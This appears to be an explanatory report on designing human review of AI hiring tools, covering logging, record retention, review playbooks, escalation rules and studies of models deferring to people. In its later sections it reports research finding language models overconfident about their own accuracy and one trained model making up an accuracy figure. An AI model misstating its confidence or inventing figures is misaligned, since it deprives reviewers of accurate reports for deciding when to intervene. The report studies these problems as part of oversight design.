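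In the European draft, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for the provider or an authority to verify that the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. A vendor could probably meet that standard without being able to explain why one applicant came 230th. The international draft is more useful for reviewing individual decisions because human intervention is one of its three triggers for logging, along with normal operation and automated monitoring (VDE, *EU AI Act*, 2025). An employer that wants to reconstruct individual places should still list the items it needs in its contract with the vendor.

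### How long to keep the records

The AI Act requires both providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a dispute. In the Austrian credit case, the court's expert wanted the scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored the applicant. Suppose a company deletes its records after six months. If it scores someone on 1 June and she complains on 1 September, it has already deleted the scores from December to February, which cover half of the six months before hers.

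If a harm is irreversible, the European draft requires the provider to make sure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a hiring tool, this could mean keeping logs for years, because losing out on a job to another candidate is arguably irreversible and discrimination may become visible only after several hiring rounds.

Data protection law limits what the company can keep. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. But to reconstruct one applicant's place in the ranking, the company has to keep data about 999 other people, most of whom will never complain. Cobbe and colleagues list privacy and surveillance among the risks of recording everything. *Engaged AI Governance* says that identifying individual overseers in the company's logs could also conflict with the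 overseers' privacy.

Neither draft standard seems likely to settle this conflict for employers, who still have to decide which logs they need. CEN's text allows privacy rules to limit what a log contains and how long an organisation keeps it, but requires the technical documentation to explain and justify those limits. According to VDE, organisations should put only the logs they need for legal or regulatory purposes into long-term storage, and should include user identities only where privacy permits.

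A sensible approach is to keep different items for different periods. The versions, settings, cut-off, tie-breaking rule and test results needn't identify any applicant, so the company can keep them for years. For each applicant in the pool, it can replace the name with a random number and keep only that number and the applicant's score, place and tie-breaking position. These records are still personal data while the company can link the numbers to people, but they reveal much less than 1,000 CVs.

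The CVs and extracted text are the most sensitive records and should probably be deleted first, once the time for ordinary challenges has passed. Before deleting a CV, the company can save a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. If the applicant complains later and still has the unchanged file, the company can check it against the fingerprint and run it again, though it can't recover the text that the tool originally extracted. If she complains before the deletion date, the company has to suspend deletion for the whole list, because her own file isn't enough to reconstruct her place.

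## What a review playbook tells the reviewer to do

A review playbook is a written procedure that sets out what a reviewer should check, in what order, by what criteria and with what powers. Without one, a manager may have to guess what to check, even if the company keeps every record of the review. The EDPS warns that many organisations introduce automated systems without clear protocols, so reviewers don't know when to challenge an output or whether they are allowed to. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them in a decision.

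The table sets out a playbook for the 1,000 applications. The times are invented, like the earlier figure of five minutes a file for reading, judging and deciding. Checking the input and writing a reason add half a minute each, so a file now takes six minutes.

| What the manager does | Time | Failure it guards against | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the tool suits the job | Once a round | A graduate tool ranks senior applicants | Expert advice |
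| Compares the text the tool received with the CV | 30 seconds | Missing or garbled data | Expert advice and one field study |
| Judges the application against written criteria | 4 minutes | Anchoring on the score, vague impressions | Expert advice, and mixed experiments on judging first |
| Compares her judgement with the recommendation | 20 seconds | Automation bias, overrides on a hunch | Expert advice |
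| Looks for known faults | 20 seconds | Errors the tool has made before | Some research on training |
| Decides | 20 seconds | The cut-off decides by default | Legal requirement |
| Gives a reason | 30 seconds | Rubber-stamping | Expert advice |
| Passes on what she can't settle | As needed | Guesses, and faults that affect other people | Expert advice and one investigated failure |

The support in the last column is for individual steps, so an employer can't assume the whole list works just because parts of it seem sensible.

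### Before the first file

The check on the tool's purpose comes first because a failure there spoils all 1,000 scores. It needs answers from the vendor, and Punzi and colleagues have written a useful list of what to ask. Their list breaks the AI Act's requirements for hiring tools into 94 items and 488 questions, which vendors can use to collect evidence that they comply. They leave the testing of the list to future work, and it is far too long for a manager to use. But an employer could put a few of the questions to its vendor before each round:

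- Which kinds of applicant did you test the tool on, and what should we do with a CV from outside that group?
- How will we know when two scores are too close to separate statistically?
- Can a reviewer correct the text the tool extracted, or move someone in the ranking?
- If we stop the tool halfway through, what happens to the people it has already scored?

The playbook turns the answers into instructions. If the vendor tested the tool only on CVs in English, the manager ignores the score of anyone who applied in French. If scores within three points of each other are statistically indistinguishable, she treats applicants with scores of 71 and 73 as tied, even if the cut-off falls between them.

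Somebody also has to write the criteria before the manager sees any applications. The EDPS points out that when a task has no clear right answer, reviewers need guidance on what makes a decision good. A criterion like "strong leadership" is so vague that the manager can interpret a CV to match the score. "Has managed a budget of any size, in paid or voluntary work" is much better because two people who read the same CV will usually agree on whether the applicant meets it. Three to five such criteria are probably enough for a first sift.

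The EDPS also suggests telling reviewers which kind of mistake to watch for. For example, a bank may worry more about blocking honest customers, and a hospital about missing a cancer. At the invented company, a manager reviewing the 800 recommended rejections should know that her main task is to find suitable people among them, and roughly how many needless interviews the company will accept for each one she finds. Otherwise she may guess that her boss wants a short list.

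### At each file

The manager first checks that the input is complete, because careful judgement cannot make up for missing parts of a CV. Comparing every word would take too long, so she checks the number of pages, the most recent job and the dates. The best evidence that people can catch faults this way comes from the child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania, who could look up the records behind a miscalculated score, though nobody compared them with workers who lacked that access.

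Finding an error achieves little if the manager can't get it corrected. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes this problem at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, which introduced a new border watch-list system, Helios, in October 2024. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. With Helios, staff had to report errors to whoever owned the original data, but the Home Office gave them no dedicated way to do so. It also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

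In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office acknowledged that other staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. The ICO found that inaccurate information had led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. An employer could easily make the same mistake, although Helios isn't a hiring tool and the reprimand wasn't about AI. The playbook should therefore name the person who corrects an upload, and the software should let the manager attach the CV to her report.

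She then rates the applicant on each criterion as met, not met or unclear, and notes where in the file she found the evidence. The software hides the score and the rank until she has finished. Experiments on judging before seeing a system's output have had conflicting results, so this order may not make her final decisions more accurate. But it means that agreeing with the software takes her as much work as disagreeing.

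When the software reveals its recommendation, it will sometimes differ from the reviewer's own rating. A useful rule is that she may change her rating only if she can name something in the file that she had missed. A page about a charity's accounts would count, but the tool's score of 38 for the applicant would not. She should also need evidence from the file to override the tool, not just a sense that an applicant "seems promising". This is a plausible but untested remedy for both automation bias and reliance on hunches.

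If the tool explains its score, the manager should treat the explanation as a list of things to check. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easy-to-understand explanation. An explanation such as "insufficient budget experience" is similarly appealing because it is short and sounds like something a recruiter would write.

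The list of known faults should be specific to the tool and its version. At the invented company, it might include two-column CVs, career breaks, foreign qualifications and job titles the tool doesn't recognise. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real cases in which the system was wrong. It cites research on industrial process control in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. Operating a plant is different from reading CVs, so the size of any benefit in hiring is unknown. A list can also lead reviewers to focus on the faults it includes, so the manager needs a way to add new ones. Somebody should also remove faults the vendor has fixed.

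The manager can't detect discrimination from a single file, however. She can help by recording features such as career breaks whenever she sees them, which takes a second and gives someone else data to analyse at the end of the round.

The manager must have a real choice among more than two options. She should be able to advance the applicant, reject them, ask for missing information, or set the score aside and have someone else look. In another Home Office system, which helps officials review whether migrants should keep wearing GPS ankle tags, reviewers can only accept or reject the recommendation, according to the campaign group Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*. The manager's reason can be brief if it names a criterion and a place in the file, such as "no budget experience, all three jobs checked".

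The reviewer will still be unsure about some files after she has read them properly. She shouldn't settle these by following the tool, and the playbook should tell her how long she may spend on them before passing them on, and to whom.

### What the manager needs from her employer

Even a manager with an excellent playbook may be unable to follow it. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the reviewer's role. In practice, the employer has to give the reviewer authority, training, independence, time and protection from penalties for disagreeing.

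A review playbook has to specify what the reviewer has the authority to do. Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. At the invented company, the playbook should list the manager's powers, such as adding someone when all 200 interview slots are full, sending a file back for rescoring and holding the rejection emails. If she needs her director's permission for each of these, the company should name the director as the reviewer.

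Advisers in Poland's job centres could formally override a tool that sorted unemployed people, but the centres lacked several of the other conditions. Advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The software also made it hard to judge whether a classification suited the person. Because these problems occurred together, it is impossible to tell which mattered most or whether fixing one would have helped.

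Training on the tool should cover how it works, what it gets wrong, what the reviewer may do about those errors and what her review is for. The EDPS adds that the training should suit people with different levels of experience. A recruiter with 20 years' experience may need to practise reading the tool's output, while a new one may need to practise judging applications without it.

Independence is harder to arrange because the manager works for the company. In the European experiment with recruiters and bankers, professionals tended to put their employer's interests above fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. So a playbook that demands fairness may achieve little if everyone knows that the director prefers candidates from a few universities. The four-eyes principle, under which a second person reviews a decision, is a partial remedy. A second reader who sees the manager's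 decision first can check the reasoning but may also anchor on it. Working separately avoids this, but then somebody has to resolve their disagreements. The legal scholar Johann Laux suggests rotating oversight roles so that reviewers don't become too close to the people they check.

Pressure to work fast can make a review playbook useless. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them. Investigations found that many staff processed the notices without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A company that gives its manager a playbook but also sets a target of 40 files an hour is pushing her to ignore the playbook.

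The EDPS also warns that reviewers may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. In hiring, colleagues will notice if the manager advances someone the tool would have rejected and the interview goes badly, but nobody will notice a suitable applicant whom she and the tool both rejected. A company that wants honest disagreement should therefore judge her on many decisions, and on what she could have known at the time, rather than on one bad interview.

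### The effort of disagreeing

Software can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with its recommendations, even when they are allowed to. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International obtained some internal documents after a year of freedom of information requests and describes them in *Automating the hostile environment*. Officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. They also had longer to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one. The group asks what would stop officials with heavy targets and backlogs from simply accepting the recommendations.

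The Home Office described the tool more modestly to the ICO, saying that IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude certain conditions, to recommend the next immigration action that officials could consider. Its aim was to save staff time spent searching for cases. One-click acceptance is less worrying if it only means agreeing to look at someone's case, because the official still has to decide the case. But Privacy International reports that the recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal and access to services, and it argues that the design discourages proper scrutiny.

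The documents show how the Home Office designed the tool, but not how often officials accept wrong recommendations. Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and the ankle-tag tool on 18 August 2025 and asked it to order the Home Office to stop using both. The ICO doesn't appear to have published a decision by early December 2026, and its reprimand over Helios is a separate matter. The Home Office seems to have kept IPIC. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group dated 27 October, lists it among the AI tools that the immigration system is trying out or using.

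Suppose the invented company copied this design for its 800 recommended rejections, so that accepting one takes a five-second click and overriding one takes two minutes of writing. The reviewer from the earlier example, who overrides 51 of the 800, would spend 102 minutes writing explanations. The extra work may well discourage her from overriding when she is tired and the case is close.

An even bigger temptation is to skip the reading. At six minutes a file, the 800 files take 80 hours, but a manager who accepts every recommendation unread finishes in about 67 minutes. Requiring the same paperwork for every decision doesn't remove this difference if the paperwork is a tick box. It helps to require details she can only get from the file, such as her ratings and where she found the evidence. The playbook has her enter these before the recommendation appears, so she can't save time by agreeing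 with it.

There are good arguments for requiring a manager to give a written reason when she overrides the system, but they don't justify requiring nothing when she agrees with it. The managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test tended to hire people who left sooner, and having to write down a reason might have stopped them from acting on some of their hunches. Written reasons also help the vendor find faults.

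An organisation could instead require the extra effort for the more harmful decision. The manager would write a reason for every rejection, and an immigration official for every detention, whatever the tool recommended. The manager might then advance too many people to avoid writing, but the company can measure this and may accept it. She should also be able to change either kind of decision until the emails go out.

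### A hundred hours

At six minutes a file, applying the whole playbook to 1,000 applications takes 100 hours. Reading the top 200 and a random 110 of the rest takes 31 hours. Few people can concentrate on files all day. If the manager reads for four hours a day, the full review takes five weeks and the shorter one almost eight working days.

The extra 69 hours cover the 690 files that the shorter review leaves out. On average, about 17 of those applicants are suitable, so the company spends about four hours for each suitable applicant it finds if the manager recognises them all, and nearly seven if the manager recognises 60% of them. Whether that's too much depends on the job, but a company that pays an agency thousands of pounds to find a candidate can't easily call it unreasonable.

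Five managers reading for four hours a day could finish the full review in a week. They would need to apply the criteria consistently, so they might first all rate the same 20 files and discuss the differences. This adds eight hours of reading, which is worthwhile because it reduces the risk that an applicant's chances depend on which manager reads their file.

A second reader for every file would double the total to 200 hours. The company could limit second readings to the 100 applicants in places 151 to 250, which would take ten hours. Alternatively, a colleague could check the manager's 51 overrides and 51 of her agreements, which would take about five hours for each group. If the colleague checked only the overrides, the manager would learn that her decisions are reviewed only when she disagrees.

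Some parts of the six minutes are easier to shorten than others. The EDPS contrasts checking that a photograph shows someone driving, which is quick, with judging whether it shows a driving offence. Similarly, software could count pages and compare dates, but the manager still needs time to judge whether running a youth club amounts to managing people. If the company gives her one four-hour afternoon for all 1,000 files, she has about 14 seconds for each, which is too little for a review under any playbook.

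### Work that people can keep doing

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating.

Workshop participants felt better about approaches with a clearer aim. Some used what they knew about the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, and others concentrated on borderline cases. Some picked the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, so satisfaction may be a poor measure of good review. Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI's reasoning, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with colleagues. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes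 with psychological research on job design to produce twelve design considerations. The workshops explored how people experienced oversight, so they are weak evidence about how many errors each approach would catch.

Selective checking may suit the reviewer better, but if the invented company's manager reads only borderline files, the other rejections have no meaningful human involvement. The company can vary her work without skipping anyone, for example by mixing files from different parts of the ranking or alternating an hour of reading with an hour of phoning applicants.

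The later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), lasted longer and took place in a real job. It followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed 159 students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. Even at that modest rate, they found the task repetitive. They also disliked having little contact with the students or with one another, and they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

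The researchers then made six changes to the software, with mixed results. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more stimulating. Tutors also valued the sense of community they got from a feature for sharing cases. But they remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. The assistant received only one update based on it, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before exposing students to the resulting changes. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for the lack of a connection between overseers' feedback and what the system does.

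Eight tutors are too few for statistical tests, and a poor answer from a learning assistant matters less than a lost job. Still, the finding about feedback fits what happened at the border, where staff sent corrections to a team that couldn't use them. If the manager reports that the tool drops the second column of a CV, someone should tell her whether the vendor confirmed it, when the fix arrived and how many applicants it affected. This takes a few minutes and gives her a reason to report the next fault.

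### Does a checklist make review mechanical?

A sceptic could object that a playbook will produce the careless reviews it is supposed to prevent. By the 400th file, the manager may tick "input checked" and "criteria applied" without thinking, and the company will have a record that makes a careless review look careful. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent opinion piece about AI in universities, similarly argues that if staff must approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations, approval becomes routine, and everyone feels that someone has managed the risk because a human is involved.

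The objection is partly right. The playbook could also make the reviewer easier to blame, since her own ticks would be the evidence that she had checked a file. The EDPS argues that after a failure, an organisation should ask why its procedures and alerts didn't help the person in time, not only why she didn't stop it. An employer that sets an impossible workload and then disciplines the manager for a false tick has turned her into what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge".

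A manager without a playbook doesn't necessarily think harder about each file, though. She may develop a private routine, such as looking at the last employer and the university, that nobody else can examine or correct, and another manager may develop a different one. An applicant can at least challenge written criteria.

A review playbook should make some checks mechanical, such as counting pages, because they require consistency rather than insight. For the rest, it should require the manager to enter an answer specific to the file, such as "managed a budget of £40,000, page 2", rather than one that applies equally to every file, such as "criteria applied". To give the specific answer, she has to find page 2, and a colleague can check it in seconds. She should also be free to depart from the playbook if she explains why, since nobody can foresee every kind of application.

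The list should also be short. Each extra 30-second check adds more than eight hours to a round of 1,000, and managers come to see the list as a formality when its checks never find anything. The company should move checks to the start of the round, or to software, wherever it can. It can drop a check that has found nothing for several rounds, but only after planting a few errors of that kind and confirming that reviewers notice them.

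## When and how a case is escalated

The playbook tells the manager to pass on what she can't settle, but an organisation needs separate escalation routes for hard cases, suspected system faults and challenges from the people affected. A senior recruiter can judge whether running a youth club counts as managing people, but probably can't switch off the tool. Neither the recruiter nor the manager should hear an appeal against her own decision.

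AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* advises organisations to set clear escalation paths and override procedures for each AI system involved in critical decisions, and make sure someone can pause it. It doesn't suggest triggers or deadlines. Those in the table are examples for the invented company, not legal requirements.

| | Hard case | Suspected fault | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
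| Trigger | An essential criterion is still unclear after ten minutes | One error that could affect other applicants | An applicant objects to the result, in any form |
| Recipient | A senior recruiter who knows the job | A named person who can suspend the tool | Someone who took no part in the first decision and can change it |
| Deadline | Two working days | Decision on suspension the same day | Ten working days, and before anyone gets the job if possible |
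| Meanwhile | The manager holds the email and an interview slot | The company holds every rejection that the fault could have affected | The rejection stands, but the company keeps a slot open and stops deleting records |
| Answer to the manager | The decision and the reason | The cause, the affected files and what to do with them | What the appeal changed and why |
| Answer to the vendor | Examples of files the tool misread | The version, examples and a date for a fix | Any fault that the challenge revealed |

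While the manager waits for the senior recruiter's answer on a hard case, she might keep five of the 200 interview slots free as well as holding the email. If she fills every slot, the applicant can't get an interview, whatever the answer is. The manager also needs the reason for the decision. If the senior recruiter decides that a volunteer treasurer has managed a budget, the manager has to go back to the files she rejected for lack of budget experience and apply the same rule.

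Staff should be able to report a fault with little evidence, because a missed fault can deprive dozens of people of an interview, while a false report takes only a few hours to check. A manager who notices that a two-column CV is missing half its text shouldn't have to prove that the tool does this every time. Her report should go to someone inside the company, because the vendor may need weeks to repair the software and can't pause the company's rejection emails. In the EU, this person would also carry out the company's duty to suspend a tool that may pose a risk even when used as instructed.

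If the fault affects only the 60 two-column CVs, the manager can suspend the tool for those, read them by hand in six hours, and keep using it for the rest. This is reasonable only if somebody has checked that the tool reads other layouts correctly. Before the company switches the tool back on for two-column CVs, it should rescore the ones that revealed the fault.

An appeal should go to someone who doesn't report to the manager, since most people are reluctant to tell their boss she was wrong. If the appeal reveals a fault that may have affected other applicants, as with the two-column CVs, the person who hears it should also file a fault report.

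### The escalation record

The decision record should link to a separate entry for each escalation. For the two-column fault, it might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who raised it | The hiring manager |
| When | 4 March, 10:40 |
| On what material | Two CVs and the text the tool extracted from them |
| What she asked | "Does the tool drop the second column, and who else is affected?" |
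| Who answered, and when | The head of recruitment systems, 4 March, 15:10 |
| What changed | 60 rejections on hold, and the tool suspended for two-column CVs |
| Why | Both extracted texts lack the second column |

The wording of the question affects whether it gets a full answer. If the manager writes "please look at this CV", the head of systems may fix the CV and consider the matter closed. A specific question makes it obvious when part of it hasn't been answered.

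The times show whether an answer arrived before the decision took effect. If the rejection went out at noon and the reply came at 15:10, the escalation didn't protect that applicant. The company should also keep entries for escalations that changed nothing. Without them, it can't tell how often a given kind of doubt is justified, which it needs to know to decide which doubts are worth escalating.

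### When doubt is worth the cost

A second opinion costs money, and so does an uncorrected mistake. Let q be the chance that the current decision is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a review. Leaving the decision alone has an expected cost of q × L, so escalation is worthwhile if

q × L > c, or q > c / L

With a review cost of £20 and a loss of £1,000, the threshold is 2%. Of the tool's 800 recommended rejections, 20 (2.5%) are wrong. A reviewer who knows only that average would escalate all 800, which would cost £16,000 and prevent up to £20,000 of losses.

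DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost if the estimates of q are accurate, and that a consistent bias in the estimates raises the cost. Here, a tool that understates its chance of error by just one percentage point would escalate only cases with a true chance of error above 3%, so it would no longer escalate the average rejection.

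The formula assumes that the second reviewer is always right. If she recognises only 60% of wrongful rejections, each review prevents 60% as much loss, and the threshold rises to 20 / (0.6 × 1,000), or about 3.3%. The reviewer who knows only the average should then escalate nothing. The threshold would rise further if the second reviewer also advanced cases that were rightly rejected.

Choosing L is the hard part. If the company counts only its own loss from missing a good candidate, L might be £200, which gives a threshold of 10%. If it also counts the applicant's loss, L might be £5,000, which gives a threshold of 0.4%. The formula can't settle how much an applicant's interests should count, but the company has to state its assumption to use it.

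Time is usually the tighter limit. If the senior recruiter has 40 hours and each review takes half an hour, she can review 80 of the 800 files and should choose the 80 with the highest q. A random 80 would contain two of the 20 suitable applicants on average. If selecting files by a good measure of doubt raised that to ten, the other 720 files would contain the remaining ten, or about 1.4%. That is below the 2% threshold, so the company would lose little by stopping at 80.

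The company can estimate q from its own escalation records. If the senior recruiter overturned six of the last 100 rejections in which the manager had marked a criterion "unclear", 6% is a reasonable estimate for the next such rejection. Cases involving an applicant just below the cut-off, a known fault, or a disagreement between the manager and the tool may need separate estimates.

The threshold should also depend on how many cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends the question to a queue for experts. The best policy takes the cost of reviewing each new case and adds the cost of the delay it causes. If one more file in the senior recruiter's queue causes £10 worth of delay, the threshold rises from 2% to 3%.

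Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system learns the right answer only for questions it sends to an expert. If early results make a group of answers look reliable when it isn't, the system stops sending them and the error goes undetected. They propose assuming the worst about any group with few reviewed cases, so that the system keeps sending those cases until it has enough evidence. An employer could make the same mistake by deciding after one good round that nobody with a score under 40 needs a second look. The researchers' model assumes that experts are always right, which is probably too optimistic for recruiters.

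### Why a tool's own confidence is a weak guide

Many tools report a confidence level, but this may not reliably identify the 80 doubtful files, because a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that the answer is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence models gave to their correct and incorrect answers. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from a user.

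DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, including loan approvals, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. An overall estimate can be nearly correct and still hide large errors on particular decisions. GPT-5-mini's was 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

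The models also differed widely in how accurate a prediction had to be before they acted on it. Some escalated half the time when predictions were about 54% accurate, and others still did so when accuracy was over 90%. Telling one small model that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation barely helped unless the model also reasoned at length before choosing. Further training on worked examples of how to weigh the two produced almost perfect choices, but only when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, and about 16% of its choices were wrong. Newer models may do better, but an employer would have to test the one it uses.

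The most relevant test for hiring is small. In *CreateScore*, Roy (2026) had a small language model judge 61 synthetic CVs on five criteria each. A separate statistical model estimated the uncertainty of each of the 305 judgements, and the system escalated the 68 most uncertain to a much larger language model. The small model disagreed with the larger one on 16.2% of the escalated judgements and 19.4% of the rest, so a random selection would have worked about as well. Roy treated the larger model's answers as the standard, and they may have been wrong too, but the result is a good reason to test an uncertainty measure before relying on it.

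A predictor trained on a model's past mistakes can do better. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes one that gave many answers less than a 1% chance of being right when the model had stated 100% confidence in them. All of those answers were wrong. Even so, in a company helpdesk example, people would have had to review 79% of the responses to bring overall accuracy to 95%. That is a useful saving over reviewing everything, but still far more work than reviewing one file in ten.

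Knowing why a case is uncertain can be as useful as knowing how uncertain it is. In content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) separates cases where evidence is missing from cases that the policy doesn't cover. A hiring manager can resolve missing evidence by asking the applicant for the rest of the CV. But if the criteria don't say whether voluntary work counts, more information about the applicant won't help, and the question should go to whoever wrote the criteria.

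A single threshold may also affect groups differently. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) warns that if a system is less confident in some languages, it will send more of those speakers' requests to human review, which can mean longer waits. An employer that recruits in several languages should compare escalation rates and waiting times across them.

### Learning when to defer to a person

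A tool can be unsure about a case that a person would also get wrong. Learning-to-defer methods therefore estimate how likely the person is to be right, as well as the model. In the basic version, described in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the system hands a case to the person if the person is at least as likely as the model to be right.

Suppose the tool has a 70% chance of being right about a vague CV and the manager has a 65% chance. A simple confidence threshold would probably send her the CV, although she is more likely than the tool to make a mistake. If another CV lists an unusual foreign qualification, the tool might have a 90% chance of being right and a manager who knows the country a 98% chance, so a system that learns to defer would send it to her.

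The manager's chance of being right also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and sends her fewer cases when she seems to be tiring. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed methods that ignore time, but the people in these tests were simulated. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a similar method that also accounts for people improving with practice before they tire. It too relies on a simulated reviewer.

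Employers would struggle to use either method, because both learn from cases where the right answer is known, and hiring has few of these. Any rejections the tool made on its own would also still be automated decisions. An employer that wants human decisions can instead have the manager read every file, then use these methods to choose which ones get a second reader.

### A risk score that decides how many people look

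A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening used AI risk scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In Sweden's usual system, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the design and the interim results for about 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group.

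When the AI failed to produce a score, as it did for 306 women, the examination went through the standard double reading, so a technical failure led to more human attention. Radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists reassessed them and decided together. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found at screening | Examinations per cancer |
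|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The score therefore directed second readings mainly to the cases that included most of the cancers. In the interim results, the number of readings fell by 44.3%, and 1.5% of women in each group were recalled unnecessarily.

The final results cover nearly 106,000 women. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether more cancers would appear between screenings with AI support, which would suggest that single readers had missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. Screening caught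 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

These results are much better than those of most experiments on human review. They don't show that the split between one and two readers caused the improvement, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 to 10, and the radiologists could see the score. The trial took place at one centre with mostly experienced readers. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received unnecessary treatment, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started using the method.

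The screening design gives second readers to the cases with the highest scores, because a high score means a likely cancer and a missed cancer is the worst mistake. An employer adapting the design should instead give second readers to the rejections most likely to be wrong, because the worst mistakes in hiring are among applicants with low scores.

Even with this design, the radiologists read every low-risk examination. Lång and colleagues assume a reading speed of 50 examinations an hour, so it took about 100 hours to find each cancer among examinations scored 1 to 7. The manager needs about four hours to find each suitable applicant in the pile of 800, if she recognises them all. A missed cancer is far worse than a missed interview, but an employer can't justify leaving low-scoring applications unread by saying that the applicants are too unlikely to be suitable.

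### Language models as first reviewers

A company could also have a language model check the tool's recommendations and escalate only those that differ from the model's own output. This check wouldn't count as human involvement in the rejections that aren't escalated, but it might find errors for the manager to look at.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as reviewers of restaurant recommendations. A user had asked for a restaurant that met several criteria, and the reviewing model had to accept or reject another assistant's choice. Each choice was either correct or failed exactly one criterion, and the customer reviews shown always included evidence of any error. The researchers varied the explanation that came with the recommendation, from none, to a four-step summary, to a description of a check of each criterion. The most elaborate version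 added a specific claim that the assistant had verified the criterion that the wrong choice failed.

The reviewers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average whatever the account contained, even a false claim of careful checking. But three of the five models rejected far more correct recommendations when the account was detailed.

| Reviewing model | Correct recommendations rejected, no account | With the most elaborate account |
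|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

The two Claude rates are in ascending order, and the researchers found no clear effect of the accounts on either Claude model. Length alone doesn't explain the increase in false alarms in the other models, because the rate levelled off between the detailed account and the longer, most elaborate one. The models seem to have found more to doubt when an account made more claims of checking. The researchers wrote the accounts as standard texts to accompany each recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reviewing model itself reasons for longer.

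Part of the problem was that, in the first version, the models couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. The researchers easily fixed this by adding the restaurant's name, which lowered Qwen's rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65% and Gemma's from 58% to 30%. Reported confidence wouldn't have exposed the rest of the problem, because Qwen's averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

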